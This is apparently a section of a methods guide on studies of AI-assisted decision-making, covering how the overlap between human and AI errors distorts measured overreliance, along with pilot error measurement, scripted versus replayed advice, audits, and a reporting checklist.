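Researchers should be most cautious about quoting a level of overreliance from a study that fixed only the adviser's accuracy. In the example above, the same behaviour produced a level of 51% or 93%, depending on the overlap in errors. Counting only cases where the adviser contradicts the participant removes this problem, but the rate can still depend on where the errors fall. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study, for example, participants accepted between 12% and 34% of the wrong advice that contradicted them.

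The pattern of errors can also distort estimates of how much people gain from advice and how useful a human check is. Claims of complementarity are especially vulnerable because they often rest on a difference of a few points. Suppose an adviser is 80% accurate and a person working alone is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the person would be right in 70% of the cases where the adviser is wrong. If both are wrong in 18% of all cases, that figure falls to 10%. A study of human oversight that scatters the AI's errors at random could therefore make the overseer look seven times as useful as they would be if the errors overlapped this heavily.

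Differences between interfaces are safer, provided that everyone sees the same advice. If one interface leads people to accept more right advice and less wrong advice than another, it will produce better decisions at any level of overlap, though the size of the benefit will vary.

However, many interfaces that reduce acceptance of wrong advice also reduce acceptance of right advice. Suppose an interface that encourages caution lowers the earlier participant's acceptance of wrong advice from 30% to 10%, and of right advice from 60% to 50%.

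| | Independent errors | 18% joint errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original interface | 80.2% | 76.6% |
| Cautious interface | 80.6% | 75.8% |

The cautious interface gives slightly better results with independent errors and slightly worse results with 18% joint errors, although the adviser's accuracy is the same. Caution helps only when the participant alone is right, and overlapping errors make those cases rare. The adviser alone is right 1.7 times as often as the participant alone with independent errors, and six times as often with 18% joint errors. To improve results, a more cautious interface therefore has to lower the acceptance rate for wrong opposing advice by more than 1.7 percentage points with independent errors, or more than six with 18% joint errors, for each point by which it lowers the rate for right opposing advice. The cautious interface in the example lowers it by two points for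 each point. This matters for techniques like cognitive forcing, whose benefit in the meal-planner study came entirely from the questions on which the AI was wrong.

The comparison can also change if an interface highlights a cue that predicts errors in a real system but not in the study. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photos with technical specifications. Some participants saw only its overall prediction, while others also saw its separate predictions from the photos and from the specifications. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not those two predictions agreed.

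Seeing the separate conclusions made people follow the AI more when the two conclusions agreed, whether or not the AI was right, but made no difference when they conflicted. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the display makes advice more persuasive without making errors easier to detect.

Because the advice was equally accurate whether or not the system's parts agreed, the experiment could show that people were reacting to the agreement itself. But this also meant that agreement gave no information about whether the advice was right, whereas researchers who build such systems usually treat disagreement between the parts as a warning sign. Suppose a real system were right 90% of the time when its parts agreed and 60% when they didn't, with equal numbers of each. It would still be 75% accurate overall. If people reacted to the display in the same way, more of the advice it persuaded them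 to accept would be right, so an interface that seemed only persuasive in the experiment could improve their decisions.

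## Building realistic errors into a study and reading studies without them

Researchers can avoid many of these distortions by measuring where people and a real model make errors before deciding what the adviser will recommend. This requires a pilot study and at least one model that can attempt the task, even if participants will see only scripted advice.

### Measuring errors on the candidate cases

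Researchers start by having people answer the candidate cases without advice. These people should come from the same population as the main study's participants and have the same screen, time limit and payment. People who have ten seconds per question, for example, will make different mistakes from people who have ten minutes. Published human scores are usually a poor substitute. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Of these reports, 49 gave a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit.

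In the pilot for their three-adviser experiment, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had about 100 people answer each case, which gave each case's score a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A smaller pilot is enough to sort cases roughly into easy and hard, but risky for picking out the few hardest. Some cases look hard only because pilot participants happened to do badly on them, and scores on those cases will rise in the main study. The researchers compared their pilot scores with the first answers in the main experiment and found an average difference close to zero. That is reassuring, but a rise on the hardest cases and a fall on the easiest could cancel out in an average over 50 cases.

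The researchers then run one or more models on the same cases, giving them the same information that people had. They should save the full output, along with the model's version, the date and the prompt. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so it helps to run each case several times to see which errors recur.

Researchers can fill in the joint error table. Suppose there are 400 candidate cases, half easy and half hard. People have a 90% chance of being right on each easy case and a 50% chance on each hard one. The model gets 40 cases wrong, 8 easy and 32 hard.

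| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 86.4% | 42% | 64.2% |
| Only the person right | 3.6% | 8% | 5.8% |
| Only the model right | 9.6% | 42% | 25.8% |
| Both wrong | 0.4% | 8% | 4.2% |

The model is wrong on 10% of all cases, and people would be right on 58% of those (5.8 / 10). This share is a better target for a simulation than phi, because phi's meaning depends on the adviser's accuracy.

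The estimate of 58% is based on only 40 errors, so it needs a confidence interval. Klein and colleagues use bootstrapping to calculate one for error consistency, and the method also works here. A program repeatedly draws 400 cases at random from the pool, allowing repeats, and recalculates the share each time. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For measuring error consistency, Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of about 75% and no higher than 90%. Many current models are more accurate than that on ordinary cases, so researchers will need a larger pool to observe enough errors.

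### Replaying, selecting and scripting

The simplest way to use these measurements is to draw 40 cases at random for each participant and replay the model's answers. Participants then see the model's real mistakes, with the original wording and confidence scores, on a realistic mix of cases, but they see only four mistakes on average.

A recording also can't react to the participant. A chatbot that has read someone's answer may repeat it, as GPT-4 often did in the trial by Everett and colleagues, or explain where that person went wrong. A replay study misses both effects. On a yes-or-no task, researchers could partly fix this by recording two answers for each case, one after telling the model that the user thinks "yes" and one after telling it that the user thinks "no". Each participant would then see the recording that matches their first answer. This covers only the model's first reply,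 so studying a longer conversation requires a live model.

Researchers who want more errors can select cases so that the replayed answers reach a target accuracy. For an accuracy of 75% in 40 trials, they would draw ten cases that the model got wrong and 30 that it got right. On average, that gives 18 easy cases and 22 hard ones. People's unaided accuracy falls only slightly, from 70% to 68%, but the adviser's accuracy on hard cases falls from 84% in the full pool to 64% in the trials. Participants who learn from experience will therefore trust it less on hard cases than they should trust the real model.

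Selection also makes the model's confidence scores misleading. In the full pool, the model gives nine right answers for each wrong one, and in the selected cases it gives three. If its scores were accurate in the full pool, the odds that its advice is right in the selected cases are a third of what each score implies. Advice shown with 90% confidence will be right 75% of the time, and advice shown with 60% confidence will be right about 33% of the time. Researchers should recalculate the scores for the selected cases or show no scores.

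The third method is to write a script that matches the measured overlap. Researchers could keep 20 easy and 20 hard cases and put two errors on the easy ones and eight on the hard ones, as the real model did. With ten versions of the script, they can rotate the errors so that each easy case has wrong advice in one version and each hard case in four. They can then compare responses to right and wrong advice on the same case, which a single model's recorded answers don't allow.

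| | Replay | Selected replay | Matched script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's accuracy | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Errors in 40 trials | 4 on average | 10 | 10 |
| Easy and hard cases | 20 and 20 | 18 and 22 | 20 and 20 |
| Adviser's accuracy on hard cases | 84% | 64% | 60% |
| Share of errors on which people are right | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Errors on the model's own cases | yes | yes | no |

The script does not preserve whatever makes the real model fail on particular cases. If the model mostly fails on photos taken in poor light, participants may learn this from replayed errors, but not from a script that assigns errors to hard photos at random. Both the script and selection also require the adviser to be less accurate on hard cases than the real model. No mix of cases could avoid this problem, since the model is right 84% of the time even on the hard ones.

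Researchers who use contingent advice can match the overlap with each participant's own errors. Klein and colleagues provide formulas for an adviser that copies the participant on some cases and answers independently on the rest. If people are right on a share h of cases, the adviser on a share m, and the target error consistency is κ, then

share of cases to copy = κ(h + m − 2hm) / (2h(1 − h))

accuracy on the other cases = (m − share copied × h) / (1 − share copied)

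If a participant is right 70% of the time and researchers want an adviser that is right 80% of the time, with an error consistency of 0.29 (a phi of 0.3), the adviser should copy 26% of the participant's answers and be right on 84% of the other cases. As usual with contingent advice, weaker participants will get a less accurate adviser unless researchers adjust the settings for them.

Replay is best for claims about a particular model. Selection suits studies that need more of that model's real mistakes, and a matched script suits studies that need to compare right and wrong advice on the same cases.

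### One network at three levels of accuracy

Researchers can also vary a real model's accuracy by changing its training. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) did this with VGG-19, an image-recognition network from 2014. Participants sorted photos into 16 categories, such as clock, bear and bicycle. The researchers distorted the 256 photos with eight levels of noise, so that people's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to little better than guessing.

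A pilot study with 145 people measured human accuracy at each level of noise. The researchers then trained three versions of the network on noisy photos. The version trained on only a tenth of the batches was less accurate than people on average, the version trained once on all of them was about as accurate as people, and the version trained ten times on all of them was more accurate.

The main experiments had 135 participants, who each used one version of the network. They didn't know how accurate it was, but they saw the right answer after every trial. In one experiment, 60 people saw the network's suggestions along with the photo and averaged 57%, 62% and 68% accuracy with the three versions. In the other, 75 people answered first and then revised, and averaged 56%, 61% and 65%. The researchers found no evidence that the order mattered, although with 20 to 25 people per group they could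 have missed a modest difference.

Even the weakest network improved people's accuracy, because they tended to follow it when they were unsure and its confidence was high. With either of the two better networks, people scored about the same as the network alone. Tejeda and colleagues count this as complementarity, but it doesn't meet the stricter standard of beating both the person alone and the network alone.

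The study also shows how to estimate an individual's reliance without asking for a first answer, whereas the control-group method described earlier gives only a rate for each case. In the experiment with immediate suggestions, people worked without AI on a quarter of the trials. The researchers used these trials to estimate each person's skill and each photo's difficulty. From those estimates, they calculated how likely each person was to classify a particular photo correctly without AI. They could then infer how readily that person switched to opposing advice.

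This design uses a real model's mistakes at several levels of accuracy, without false statements about how good the model is. But a network trained for longer may fail on different photos and express different levels of confidence, as well as making fewer mistakes, so accuracy alone may not explain the differences between the groups. The same problem could arise in a study that compared small and large versions of a current language model. Researchers should report a joint error table for each version.

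### An audit for clinics

In October 2026, Amoei and colleagues proposed using the joint error table to decide whether a hospital or clinic should adopt a language model. In their paired-error audit, clinicians record a diagnosis and a plan before they see the model's. The site runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both sets of answers against a reference standard it chose in advance.

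In their invented example, a site audits 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong on 8.0% of them, the model alone on 6.0%, and both on 1.5%, so clinicians are wrong on 9.5% overall and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), or about seven. The site finds 15 (1.5%, 95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.5%), about 2.1 times as many.

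Amoei and colleagues suggest that a site might reject a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independence, a limit of about 0.86% here. The example model fails because its whole interval is above the limit. To pass, a model would need an interval entirely below the limit, which in an audit of 1,000 cases means at most two joint errors. Independent errors would produce about seven, so a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits of this size and 60% of audits with 20,000 cases. When the interval includes the limit, the site has to review more cases or restrict how it uses the model.

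A limit this close to independence is probably too strict. In the example, clinicians are right on 80% of the model's errors, and the model is right on 84% of theirs. Phi there is only about 0.1, compared with roughly 0.3 for the physicians and language models in the study by Zöller and colleagues. At the example's error rates, a phi of 0.3 would mean that both are wrong on 3% of cases, more than four times the rate expected by chance. The rule could reject nearly every model, including many that would catch most of the clinicians' mistakes. It would be more useful to set requirements for how many of the other's errors each could correct and how serious the remaining errors can be.

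Amoei and colleagues recommend a separate, tighter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. If these are 1% of cases, an audit of 1,000 would include only about ten. They also recommend repeating the audit with clinicians who use the model, because answers that clinicians and the model give separately show which errors the pair could correct but not which they will.

Laboratory researchers can have many people answer each case, which is an advantage over a clinic. The extra answers make the human scores more precise, but they don't give researchers any more of the model's errors to study.

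### Re-weighting a published study

Readers can't change which cases a published study's adviser got wrong, but they can sometimes estimate what the study would have found with a more realistic pattern. They need to know how often participants followed wrong advice on easy and hard cases, and how a real model's errors divide between the two. Then

overreliance = share of errors on easy cases × rate of following them + share on hard cases × rate of following them

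Suppose participants followed wrong advice on 10% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. If the study split its errors evenly between easy and hard cases, overreliance would be 30% (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50%). For a model that makes 80% of its errors on hard cases, the estimate would be 42% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50%).

More overreliance doesn't necessarily mean more bad decisions, because a more accurate model gives wrong advice less often. If the study's adviser was 75% accurate and participants followed 30% of its wrong advice, they followed wrong advice in 7.5% of all cases (25% × 30%). If the real model is 90% accurate and users follow 42% of its wrong advice, the estimate is 4.2% (10% × 42%).

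The calculation assumes that people would treat each kind of case the same way with the new adviser, which may well be false. In the three-adviser experiment, people accepted more wrong advice from the adviser that made human-like errors, although the cases may have caused this rather than the adviser's reputation. People may also check less carefully when an adviser is rarely wrong. Either reaction would make 42% too low.

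Many papers don't report separate overreliance rates for easy and hard cases. Raees and Papangelis note that studies of appropriate reliance often ignore task difficulty. If the researchers have published their trial-by-trial data, readers can work out each case's difficulty from the control group or from participants' first answers. Otherwise, they can calculate a range for overreliance. If overreliance was 30% with errors split evenly between easy and hard cases, and people followed wrong advice at least as often on hard cases as on easy ones, the rate on hard cases was between 30% and 60%. For a model with four fifths of its errors on hard cases, overall overreliance would be between 30% and 48%.

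Re-weighting a study's results can't make up for errors that participants never saw. If the adviser was wrong only on easy cases, readers can't use the results to estimate how people would respond to wrong advice on hard ones.

### Could a rational participant have done better?

Even a study with a realistic pattern of errors may not show that its participants decided badly. In the earlier example, a person is right 70% of the time and an adviser 80%, with independent errors. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the adviser is right 63% of the time. A person with no other clue should always switch to the adviser's answer, and would therefore follow every piece of wrong advice. Their overreliance would be 100%, although they had made the best decision available each time.

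In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to find a better one. To test this, they imagine a perfectly rational participant who takes in everything the study provides. That participant must know the options, the possible outcomes and how the researchers will score each decision, and must be able to work out how likely each outcome is, given the advice.

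Hullman and colleagues applied the test to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. It was relevant to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten (26%) gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only seven did so in every condition. Four others described their procedure too vaguely to judge. Researchers also often paid participants by one rule and assessed them by another. Only seven of the 39 studies consistently used the same rule for both. The studies all predate ChatGPT, so practice may have changed.

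One example in the paper is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. They lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that is late or pass up one that is on time. They know that the model is 80% accurate, and they see its confidence in each prediction. But they don't know how often flights are late, and the confidence score doesn't give the probability that a given prediction is right, so they can't calculate whether booking is the better choice. If people who also see explanations follow more wrong predictions, the researchers can conclude that the explanations caused this, but not that people relied on the model too much. Displaying the probability that each prediction is correct would solve the problem.

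Hullman and colleagues also found that even researchers who gave participants enough information rarely compared the results with the best attainable score. In some studies the information was inaccurate, most often because the model's stated accuracy differed from the accuracy participants experienced. The anchoring experiment by Rastogi and colleagues is an extreme case, with a stated accuracy of 85% and a shown accuracy of 58%.

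When a study passes the test, researchers can look for why participants made mistakes. Participants may start with wrong beliefs about how common each outcome is, misread the advice, combine it badly with what they already believe, or choose an option that doesn't fit their own conclusions. If a study fails the test, researchers can't distinguish these mistakes from reasonable guesses about missing information.

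Some may object that telling participants how accurate the AI is makes a study less realistic, because people who use AI at work seldom know this. Hullman and colleagues reply that researchers may leave the information out and describe what people do, but shouldn't then call that behavior biased. This seems right, and researchers can still compare interfaces without giving participants the information.

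*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate the best score a rational decision-maker could achieve by choosing between a person's first answer and the AI's. Suppose the person and the adviser in the example above work through 100 cases. Both are right on 56 and they disagree on 38. The person feels sure on 20 of the 38 and is right on 12 of those, but is right on only two of the 18 where they feel unsure. The best strategy is to keep the person's answer when they feel sure and switch to the adviser's when they don't. This gets 28 of the disagreements right and scores 84%, compared with 80% for always following the adviser.

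Someone who tosses a coin at each disagreement would switch 50% of the time, close to the ideal rate of 47% (18 out of 38), but would score only 75%. Guo and colleagues divide such a shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from switching too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from switching on the wrong cases. The best possible score for someone who switches on half the disagreements is 83.8%. The coin-tosser therefore loses only 0.2 percentage points by switching at the wrong rate and 8.8 by switching on the wrong cases, so advice to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would hardly help.

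Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-analysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants relied on the AI somewhat too much, but lost far more by misjudging which questions to follow it on. In a study of fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from people's own answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design of Lai and Tan's study was poorly suited to studying complementarity.

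Researchers can do this calculation with pilot data before they recruit anyone for the main study. However, if nearly every case is unique, an ideal score calculated as though the observed results were known in advance will exaggerate how well anyone could have done. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases.

### A checklist for authors and reviewers

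Riek (2012), in *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, reviewed 54 papers on human-robot interaction and then proposed reporting guidelines. Under these guidelines, researchers should report how many people acted as the wizard, how much training they had and whether they knew the hypothesis. Researchers should also explain what the wizard could perceive and control, and how they handled the wizard's deliberate and accidental errors. Finally, they should report what instructions participants received, what participants expected of the robot before and after the session, and whether participants found the simulation convincing.

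These questions are just as useful for a study with a hidden adviser. Studies of advice also need to report which cases the adviser got wrong and how people did on the same cases without help. The checklist below covers both kinds of information.

| Item | What authors should report | What reviewers should check |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the advice | Script, rule, hidden person, recording or live model; a model's version, date and prompt; a hidden person's training and knowledge of the hypothesis | Could the advice depend on the participant's answer? |
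| Error placement | The number, size and order of errors, and the method for choosing the cases | Do the errors rotate across cases, and do they start early enough? |
| Accuracy by case difficulty | Unaided human accuracy and the adviser's accuracy on easy and hard cases | Does the adviser mostly fail where people rarely would? |
| Agreement rate | The average, the spread between participants, and separate rates for confident and unsure answers | Did weaker participants get a less accurate adviser? |
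| Joint error table | The four shares with confidence intervals, next to a real model's if one exists | Did participants have enough chances to correct the adviser? |
| What participants knew and believed | Instructions, stated accuracy, feedback, payment rule, suspicion and debriefing | Could a rational participant have found the best decision? Do the results hold with suspicious participants included? |
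| The claim | Whether it concerns a response to an error, a difference between interfaces, or performance with a particular system | Would the claim survive a realistic accuracy and pattern of errors? |
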